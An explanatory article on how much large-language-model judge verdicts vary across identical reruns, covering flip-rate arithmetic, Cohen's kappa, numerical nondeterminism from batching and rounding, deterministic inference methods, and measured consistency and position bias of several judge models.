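# How much language model judgments vary from run to run, and when that harms people who share them

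## Model judgments, repeated runs and shared use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Most people know these programs as chatbots, but companies, researchers and public bodies also use them to check whether claims are true, mark answers, review papers and screen applications. A model used this way is a judge model, and its verdict is the output that other people act on.

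The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". An early paper on it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), proposed using models instead of people to rate chatbot answers. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and most of the paper's questions had no reference answer that a simple rule could use to check a reply.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts model judgments by how many candidates the model sees at once and by what it returns. The simplest judgment is a label. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a news article about a white humpback whale swimming off New South Wales. A summary of the article reports the capture of a humpback off the Western Isles, so the correct label is "inconsistent". A score rates one candidate with a number, such as 3 out of 5 for the coherence of a summary. For a pairwise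 preference, the model reads two chatbots' answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. A ranking orders a longer list, as when a grant office submits six applications together and gets them back strongest first.

These forms are easily converted into one another. A score becomes a label when there is a pass mark, and a ranking becomes one when there is money for only the top two applications. Most of the arithmetic below uses "pass" and "fail" to keep it short.

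A judge model may give different verdicts when it is given the same case twice, though people commonly expect machines to be consistent. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran an unchanged judge on 500 comparisons between two models and found that 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, while the total score moved by about one point in a hundred. Human adjudicators also differ in how strict they are and about which kinds of claim, and any of them may rule differently when tired. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, called such unwanted variability noise and saw computers as a cure for it: "Algorithms give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy." That is true of a points table or a fixed formula, but not of judge models as people ordinarily run them.

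### A verdict as one draw

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that a judge model produces a probability for every possible verdict word, but the user sees only one word, either the most likely or one the software has picked at random. A setting called temperature controls the random choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely word, which in principle should make every rerun identical, though hosted models can still vary.

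Let p be the probability that a judge model returns "pass" on a particular case. It depends on the case and on the setup, meaning the model, its instructions, the output format, the order of answers and the settings. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) also include in the setup the computers that serve the model and the program that reads the verdict from the reply, and they count an unreadable reply as another possible outcome.

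The probability p describes how often the judge model would return "pass" over many runs, not how likely "pass" is to be the right answer. It can also differ from the probability that the model assigns to the word "pass" at the end of one reply. Many judge models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the verdict then follows from that reasoning. The final word can therefore look nearly certain even though another run might have produced reasoning for the opposite verdict.

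If the judge gives "pass" with probability p, two runs on the same case differ with probability 2p(1−p). The first run can give "pass" and the second "fail", or the reverse, and each order has probability p(1−p).

| Probability of "pass" (p) | Two runs differ: 2p(1−p) | One run departs from the majority verdict: 1−p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The middle column is the flip rate as Ayyagari (2026) defines it in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict on a case differs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the same term for the right-hand column, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. Readers who compare flip rates across papers have to check which definition each paper uses, since at p = 0.9 the first rate is nearly double the second.

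The formula is flat near p = 0.5, so a judge model that returns "pass" with probability 0.7 gives different verdicts on two runs 42% of the time, almost as often as a fair coin would (50%). Cases like this, where the verdict probabilities are nearly even, are called close cases. Getting the same verdict on a second run is also weak evidence of stability, since two runs agree 58% of the time even at p = 0.7.

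With more than two possible verdicts, Feng and colleagues write the probability that two runs differ as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the verdicts. If a judge model returns "pass" with probability 0.6, "fail" with 0.3 and "unclear" with 0.1, the probability that two runs differ is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 54%. This formula counts every change equally, so a move from a win to a tie has the same weight as a full reversal, and a change in score from 7 to 8 has the same weight as one from 2 to 9. For scores, the typical size of the gap between runs is therefore often more useful than a flip rate.

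An investigator cannot observe p directly, only the results of B runs, of which B₁ returned "pass" and B₀ returned "fail". The share of differing pairs is then 2B₀B₁/(B(B−1)). Nine passes and one fail in ten runs give 2 × 9 × 1/90, or 20%. Substituting the observed pass share of 0.9 for p in 2p(1−p) gives 18%. This shortcut is too low on average because it also pairs each run with itself. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, but with only two runs the shortcut gives half the true rate on average. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, subtract 2B₀B₁/(B(B−1)) from one to measure a closely related quantity, how far classifiers trained on different samples of the same data agree about one person.

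The formula assumes that the runs are separate draws. If the service stores its earlier reply and sends it again, the measured flip rate falls even though the judge model is no more consistent.

An average flip rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across applicants. A flip rate of 10% over a thousand cases could mean that every case has a p of about 0.947, so that each applicant faces a small risk of an unlucky run. It could also mean that 800 cases never change while the other 200 are pure coin flips. Ayyagari therefore reports the share of cases that change at all over a fixed number of runs and the average flip rate among those cases. Their product is the overall flip rate (in the second version of the example, 20% times 50%).

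### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two runs over a set of cases is raw agreement, the share of cases on which they return the same verdict. A well-known weakness of this measure is that when one verdict is much more common than the other, two runs will often agree even if their verdicts don't depend on the cases.

Suppose a judge model screens 100 applications twice. Each run passes 90 of them, and the runs agree on 90.

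| | Second run: pass | Second run: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First run: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two runs that handed out passes at random, each at a rate of 90%, would both pass an application with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree on 82% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two runs actually fill:

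κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For an unlucky applicant, kappa is more informative than the raw agreement of 0.90, because the table shows that the second run passed five of the ten applications the first run turned down.

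If each run passed half the applications, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. In an example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, one label applies to 95% of cases, so chance agreement is 90.5% and an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than random. For a given number of labels, the formula gives two runs with the same label shares the least chance agreement when all the labels are equally common. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) incorrectly states that evenly balanced labels raise chance agreement.

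Kappa can also be low when raters almost always agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. An appendix to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Two raters answered a yes-or-no question about 100 rewritten test cases; one answered yes to all of them and the other to 98. They agreed on 98% of the cases, but their kappa was 0.00, because one rater who always says yes and another who nearly always does would agree that often by chance. The zero reflects a set of cases with almost no variety, so it would be odd to call the raters erratic.

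The same thing happens with reruns. If every application in a pile had the same 0.9 probability of passing, two runs would agree on about 82% of them, but kappa would be about zero because no application would be more likely to pass than another. Kappa rises when the judge model reliably passes some cases and reliably fails others. It therefore describes a judge on a particular set of cases, and a kappa from an easy, mixed set is a poor guide to how consistent the judge will be on borderline ones. Raw agreement, kappa and the pass rate of each run together give a fair picture. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that many studies use, also handles more than two runs, missing verdicts and scores, where it can count a gap of one point as a smaller disagreement than a gap of three.

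### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Agreement between runs is a form of reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer whose readings are consistent but always two degrees too high. Norman and colleagues give the equivalent example of a judge model that always picks whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts would be the same on every rerun but would carry no information about the answers.

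The Stanford chapter also argues that reliability is necessary for validity, because a procedure that gives a different result every time cannot be measuring anything. This is true in that extreme case, but a judge model whose verdicts on single cases sometimes change between runs can still be accurate on average. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two systems scores higher over a thousand questions.

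The average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of their average error plus their variance around their own average. In an interview with Nesterak (*A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this equation trivial but extremely important. He calls the two parts bias and noise. He was most interested in the noise between people doing the same job, such as insurance underwriters or sentencing judges. For a judge model, it helps to separate run-to-run noise, the part of a verdict's error that is drawn anew each time the same setup is run, from shared error, the part that is the same on every run and so reaches every user.

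The equation also works for labels if "pass" counts as 1 and "fail" as 0. For example, the judge model might return "pass" with probability 0.9 for each of two applicants.

- The first applicant deserves to pass. The average verdict is 0.9, which is 0.1 away from the right answer, so the shared part of the squared error is 0.01. The noise part is p(1−p) = 0.09. They add up to 0.10, and one run in ten is indeed wrong.
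- The second applicant deserves to fail. The average verdict is 0.9 away from the right answer, so the shared part is 0.81. The noise part is still 0.09, and the total is 0.90: nine runs in ten are wrong.

Both applicants have a flip rate of 18%, exactly twice the noise term, so reruns alone are not enough to distinguish their situations. Taking the majority of many runs would almost always give the first applicant the right verdict and the second the wrong one. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of agreement, which can be perfect even when every prediction is wrong.

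The two kinds of error also call for different evidence. Kahneman notes that an organization can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving its judges the same case several times and looking at the spread. It needs several judgments because a single verdict doesn't show whether it was an unlucky draw. Repeating a case does not reveal shared error. Finding that requires cases with known answers, or a change that should make no difference, such as swapping the order of two answers to see whether the preference changes with position.

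### What can change between two verdicts

When two verdicts on one case disagree, there are three candidates for what changed between them: nothing, the instructions, or the model version.

If nothing changed between the two requests, the second was a rerun, and the disagreement is run-to-run noise. If somebody reworded the instructions, altered the criteria or asked for only a label where the earlier request asked for reasons, p itself may have changed. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two judge models that each prefer answer A half the time. The first picks at random on every run, whatever the wording. The second always gives the same verdict under a given wording, but half of all reasonable wordings lead it to A and the other half to B. Rerunning the same request reveals the first judge's randomness, but the second judge's sensitivity to seemingly unimportant wording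 choices appears only when the wording changes.

Who writes the instructions determines whether customers share the second judge's errors. If a company fixes one wording for all its customers, they all get the same answer, right or wrong. But if customers word the question themselves, their answers will split evenly, and the split will look like noise to an outside observer.

A change in model version is the remaining possible source of variation. Developers often replace their models, sometimes without changing the name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, and a judge is pinned when requests name one snapshot. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares a new judge model to a new measuring instrument, whose readings may not differ from the old one's by a constant amount. The new judge may score one criterion more harshly and another more leniently, and it may fail to detect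 a distinction that the old judge could.

In practice these changes happen together. If a journal revises its guidelines and the provider updates its model between March and June, an editor who compares verdicts from the two months cannot tell which change caused a difference, or whether a plain rerun in March would have produced it too. Even when only the wording changes, the comparison includes some run-to-run noise, because each verdict is a single sample. Researchers therefore rerun each setup unchanged to measure this noise before they attribute a difference to the wording, and some also divide the total variation by source.

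### Three ways to share a judge

How much variation between runs matters to the people affected depends partly on how they get their verdicts. For example, a judge model might rate a disputed news claim as true on some runs and false on others, with the probability p of a "true" rating well away from 0 and 1.

When each reader calls the judge model separately, two readers can get opposite answers to the same question. This random variation tends to average out over many readers, but any error common to all the calls remains.

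A website can store a verdict by asking the model once and showing everyone that answer. Programs routinely do this to save money and time. In the experiments in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), for instance, the software sends a recurring prompt once and reuses the reply whenever the prompt comes up again. Readers of a stored verdict never contradict each other, but the answer still comes from a single run, and if that run happened to be wrong, every reader gets the same mistake. This is not shared error in the sense above, because another run might have given the right answer.

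Repeated tries are different because one interested party controls the number of runs. The politician who made the claim can submit it repeatedly and publish only a run that returned "true". Even if no single run is biased, this favours whoever has the most patience or the most money for requests.

Real systems mix these arrangements. A university might store the first verdict on each application but run the model again if an applicant appeals. Applicants who pass the first time keep that verdict, while those who fail and appeal are judged a second time.

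## Why identical requests can produce different verdicts

### From word scores to a verdict

Before each token of its reply, a token being a word or part of a word, a judge model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the formula, in which the probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If only "pass" and "fail" have a realistic chance, this reduces to

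P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

where the gap is the score of "pass" minus the score of "fail". For a gap of 1, the results are:

| Temperature | Probability of "pass" | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 62% | 47% |

If "pass" has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns "pass" if the number is below 0.73. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, which always produces the same series from the same starting value, or seed. Fixing the seed therefore makes a sampled verdict exactly repeatable, provided the model's scores are the same again.

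*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers most often set a judge model's temperature to 0.1 or 1.0. With the scores in the table, a judge practically never changes its verdict at 0.1, while two runs at 1.0 disagree 39% of the time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

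Temperature has much less effect on shared error than on variation between runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 judge models scored essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and 0. The higher setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge, but each judge's average severity moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000. Only one judge's scores were fully repeatable at a temperature of 0.

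### The Japanese safety-evaluation code

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found both problems in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program published by the Japan AI Safety Institute. A judge model in the program returns pass or fail. The program requested verdicts without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on single items near the pass mark reached about 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss.

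Setting the temperature to zero removed some of the flips. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs, even when a further setting restricted the software to the highest-scoring token. The program had never set the temperature to zero, but these results show that doing so would not have guaranteed a repeatable verdict, though seven items are too few to estimate a flip rate. Anthropic has since withdrawn the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so users of those models can't apply even this partial fix.

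With only one candidate left, random sampling cannot change the output. Unless the providers ignored the setting, the scores must have differed between identical requests.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

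- If it starts with the large number, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- If it starts with the small ones, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A language model computes its scores through a vast number of such additions, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. The order of the additions can differ between two identical requests. A common explanation, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, is that a graphics chip performs many additions at once, and the order depends on how it happens to schedule them.

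Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quotes their wording and disagrees in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. He argues that the computation behind a model's reply normally contains no step whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

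The post attributes the variation to batching instead. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together, and batch size varies with traffic. In a large batch, each core of the chip can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The same requests in the same batches would always give the same replies, but users can't control what other people are sending at that moment.

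A later experiment supports this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a small model twice on its own and then in a batch of 32. The model's top choice of token never differed between the two solo runs, but it changed in the batch at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%.

### How a near-tie flips

Rounding differences are so small that they can change which token ranks first only when the top two scores are close. All 62 of those changes occurred where the scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

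Suppose a judge model at temperature zero is about to write its verdict on a close case. Its two leading scores differ by 0.0625, which is one step between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range 8 to 16. An identical second request arrives when the server is busier, and each score moves by one step.

| | Score of "pass" | Score of "fail" | Probability of "pass" at temperature 1 | Verdict at temperature 0 |
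|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 12.3125 | 12.2500 | 51.6% | pass |
| Second request | 12.2500 | 12.3125 | 48.4% | fail |

The disturbance reverses the verdict at temperature zero but would hardly matter at temperature 1, where it changes the chance of a pass by only three percentage points. A case with a gap of 1 gives different verdicts on 39% of pairs of runs at temperature 1 but would almost always get the same verdict at temperature zero. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured one small model in BF16, 99.9% of the disturbances to the gap were no larger than 0.375.

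Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie between two possible next tokens as a model solved a problem. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On different equipment, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities across 50 runs, using four models and four types of chip. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The formula for P(pass) explains this: at temperature 1, a small change in the gap changes p by about p(1−p) times as much. That multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that counting the tokens with mid-range probabilities in a single run may therefore be enough to estimate how exposed a reply is to this variation. For a judge that reasons before answering, the count would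 have to include the reasoning as well as the final word.

### One changed word in a long chain of reasoning

Near-ties are rare at any one position, but a reasoning judge may write thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token had an independent 0.2% chance of changing, a one-token verdict would change in 0.2% of reruns, while a 500-token reply would differ somewhere in 63% of them (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

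Runs of the same prompt can diverge quickly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) found that changing the batch size in BF16 changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. By the twentieth token, 25% of the pairs of runs differed. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

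An early word in a judge model's reasoning can settle the verdict. Suppose that "the budget is" is almost equally likely to continue with "detailed" or "vague". The sentences that follow will build on whichever word appears, and by the end of the reply one verdict, "pass" or "fail", may be much more likely than the other.

Khatri's experiment used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and return a verdict such as "spam" or "not spam". The probes' verdicts changed between two runs in 12.9% of cases when the runs' tokens had diverged, but in only 0.12–0.15% when the tokens were the same.

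Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on final answers, though their models were solving problems, not making judgments. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For the two models without long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points. The 9.15-point figure, equivalent to fewer than three of the 30 problems, reflects changes in equipment and batch size, not reruns under fixed conditions. On a larger set of problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one point, even though more than 90% of its replies diverged somewhere. Many of these divergences must have left the answer unchanged or cancelled out in the total.

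### Expert routing, caching and hardware

Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of their many specialised sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing can depend on what else is in the batch and how the server balances its load, even when it involves no chance. A token sent to different sub-networks is processed with different weights, which can change the scores by more than a rounding error would.

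Caching can also change the order of addition. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and some software adds the stored and new numbers separately. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, the software works in blocks of 32, so 128 numbers make four blocks. If 80 of them are cached and 48 are new, the cached numbers take three blocks and the new ones take two, so the software combines five partial sums instead of four.

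Two identical requests may also run on different machines. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat more variation when the work was split across four chips rather than two, and small differences between chip types.

The size of these disturbances is hard to predict from published results. Fu and colleagues found that they grew with batch size, Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no dependence on batch size between 2 and 64. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found a model that showed no disturbance on texts of 512 tokens, but batching disturbed the gap at more than half of the positions on texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the server was repeatable.

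### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share a batch. To add 1,000 numbers, ordinary software might split them into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab's version uses a fixed part size of 256, so it makes three parts of 256 and one of 232 however busy the server is. With this method, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical.

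The method is slower because it gives up some techniques for keeping every core busy. In the company's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models. In its tests, one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. That version did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. The *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, another serving program, describes an optional switch that works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Whoever runs the server controls the switch, so a customer who rents a judge model from a provider can't turn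 it on.

Another approach is to keep more digits. When Yuan and colleagues ran their reasoning model in a 32-bit format, 2.2% of replies diverged, compared with more than 90% in BF16 on the same problem set. The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

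Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the server. During training, they penalized the model whenever the gap between the scores of its two top-ranked tokens fell below a margin, set at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance. On school-level mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of flipped tokens from 197 to 128 and the share of replies that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, compared with a model given ordinary training on the same problems.

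Accuracy, however, fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, as the penalty encourages a clear lead for whichever token is already ahead, even if that token is wrong. The remaining flips were no harder to trigger, with a median gap of 0.125 with or without the penalty. The benefit also disappeared on programming tasks. The trained models had at most about half a billion parameters, far fewer than most judge models, so the size of the trade-off at larger scales is unknown. A 29% reduction in diverging replies does not replace batch-invariant arithmetic for someone who needs the same verdict every time.

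### The case against forced determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical replies are the wrong goal, because a language model represents a distribution over answers, and forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty and its rare failures. If a model produces a dangerous reply once in 200 samples, a single deterministic run will probably miss it. Similarly, a perfectly repeatable judge at temperature zero would always pass an application with a 52% chance of "pass", just as it would one with a 99% chance, and nobody could tell from the verdicts which applicant had been close to failing. Joshi and colleagues would prefer the distribution of replies to stay the same across machines and over time, even if single replies differ.

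This is a good reason not to treat a repeatable verdict as a confident one, but a weaker objection to batch-invariant arithmetic. The flips that remain at temperature zero are a poor guide to uncertainty, because a one-word verdict with a 73% chance of "pass" would almost never flip. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty, not numerical noise. Repeatable arithmetic also allows deliberate sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, so an examiner can draw 20 verdicts at temperature 1 with 20 seeds and see how they split, and someone else with the same setup can reproduce them all.

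## How often verdicts change on an unchanged rerun

Ayyagari measured run-to-run noise in four judge models at temperature zero: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. All four ran on Google's cloud platform, which reported the same version of each model throughout the experiment.

The judges assessed ten chatbots on three standard question sets. Ayyagari generated the chatbots' answers once, so that only the judging could vary, and ran every judgment ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), the judge compared a chatbot's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picked the better answer or declared a tie. On MT-Bench (80 two-part questions), the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari then measured how often the result of which of two chatbots did better on a question changed between runs, including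 changes to or from a tie.

| Judge model | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Change of lead, MT-Bench (first parts only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Ayyagari stopped the missing run early to limit costs. The MT-Bench column leaves out the second part of each question because the judges saw it without the earlier conversation. Scores for those parts were less stable, and Gemini's rate of changed leads rose from 5.39% to 7.54%.

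Haiku's flip rate on the first two question sets was about a fortieth of Sonnet 4.5's. Part of that gap may exist because Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from reusing stored replies. Every judge changed some verdicts, so the platform cannot have reused a stored reply every time, but it may have done so more often for Haiku than for the other judges. The true flip rates could therefore be higher than the table shows.

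### Few cases change, but those change often

Gemini returned the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, the verdict changed at least once for 13.5% of comparisons, and pairs of runs on those disagreed 39.1% of the time.

On cases where the verdict changed at least once, the rate of disagreement between runs was similar for every judge, at 34% to 40%. The share of cases that changed at all varied much more. Dividing each flip rate on Arena-Hard by this disagreement rate gives a share of about 0.4% for Haiku, 9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on about 24% of cases.

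Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the flip rate for a single case depends on how its ten verdicts split.

| Split of ten verdicts | Pairs of runs that differ | Flip rate for the case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 9 of 45 | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 16 of 45 | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 21 of 45 | 47% |
| 6 to 4 | 24 of 45 | 53% |
| 5 to 5 | 25 of 45 | 56% |

When a verdict changes on a rerun, the case is usually a fairly close one for that judge, and a third run could easily go either way. In the cases that changed, Ayyagari found that two runs disagreed at an average rate close to 40.7%, which is the rate expected if every split from 1–9 to 9–1 is equally common. If most of those cases had only one odd verdict in ten, the average would have been near 20%. Only 26% of Gemini's changing cases on Arena-Hard had a single dissenting run.

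Both figures depend on the number of runs, because more runs reveal more of the cases that change only occasionally. This raises the share of changing cases and lowers their average flip rate. If every non-unanimous split were equally common, the average flip rate would be 50% with five runs and 37% with twenty, so studies with different numbers of runs are hard to compare on these measures.

### What happens to the ranking

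Gemini's changed verdicts hardly affected its ranking of the ten chatbots. The same chatbots beat the reference model in all ten runs, and the top chatbot, top three and top five never changed.

Averaging over many questions makes a chatbot's win rate vary much less between reruns than a single verdict does. The noise variance of a single pass-or-fail verdict is half its flip rate, so a flip rate of 4.94% gives a variance of about 0.025. Over 500 questions, the standard deviation of the win rate is √(0.025/500), or about 0.7 percentage points. Ties count as half a win and can only reduce this figure. Most of the chatbots' win rates were further apart than that.

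Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%. This 0.3-point gap is smaller than the calculated noise in the gap between two chatbots, which is up to 0.8 points. Gemini's verdicts reversed the order of the two models in four of the ten runs.

The Sonnet judges changed their rankings more. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five also differed in at least 36% of pairs, even though Haiku almost never changed a verdict, because two chatbots were nearly tied for fifth place. A grant office that funds the top five applications would have the same problem if the fifth and sixth were that close, even with a judge as steady as Haiku. All four judges put the same chatbot first in every run.

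Ayyagari also tested whether noise in the judging or the choice of questions makes the ranking more uncertain. Ayyagari drew 20,000 new samples from the question set, picking one judge run for each question and recalculating the scores each time. Two neighbouring chatbots counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. With Gemini as judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable. The count stayed at six when Ayyagari removed the judge's noise, and fell to three when the questions stayed fixed and only the verdicts varied.

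Across seven combinations of judge and question set, the choice of questions left some pairs of chatbots indistinguishable, and the judge's noise added only one more. This is plausible because a win rate near 50% over 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, three times the judge's noise, although some of the sampling error cancels when two chatbots answer the same questions. A perfectly repeatable judge would therefore make these rankings only slightly more precise. But an applicant with one application has no other cases to average over, so the flip rate on that application is what matters.

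### A new version or a different judge

Switching between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 changed the ranking of chatbots on Arena-Hard more than rerunning either version did. Ayyagari compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two runs of the same version had an average tau of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so they disagreed about roughly two of the 45 pairs of chatbots. Between the two versions, tau was 0.78, so they disagreed about roughly five pairs. The newer version had a lower flip rate on Arena-Hard but changed the lead more often on MT-Bench, so an upgrade does not reliably reduce noise.

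Switching to another company's judge could change the results more. Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 had a tau of only 0.42 on Arena-Hard, so they put about 13 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval 2, any two judges had a tau of at least 0.87. For the same answers, the average MT-Bench score ranged from 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 with Gemini.

Ayyagari then checked 15 rankings that one might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. In one of the disputed cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, only the Gemini judge preferred the Gemini model. It may favour its own answers. The result may also reflect a flaw in the experiment, since a length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished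 ones.

### Consistent judges with a strong bias

Norman and colleagues tested more judges, 21 models from nine providers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. Seventeen of the models judged the same pairs of answers three to five times at temperature zero, with reply caching turned off. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder cases with objectively correct verdicts.

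The most consistent judge was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions. When Norman and colleagues swapped the two answers, Qwen's verdict changed on 19% of the MT-Bench cases and 37% of the JudgeBench cases. Its kappa against the correct verdicts on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly consistent, with an alpha of 0.988, but had a milder position bias, and its verdict changed on 12% of the swapped MT-Bench cases.

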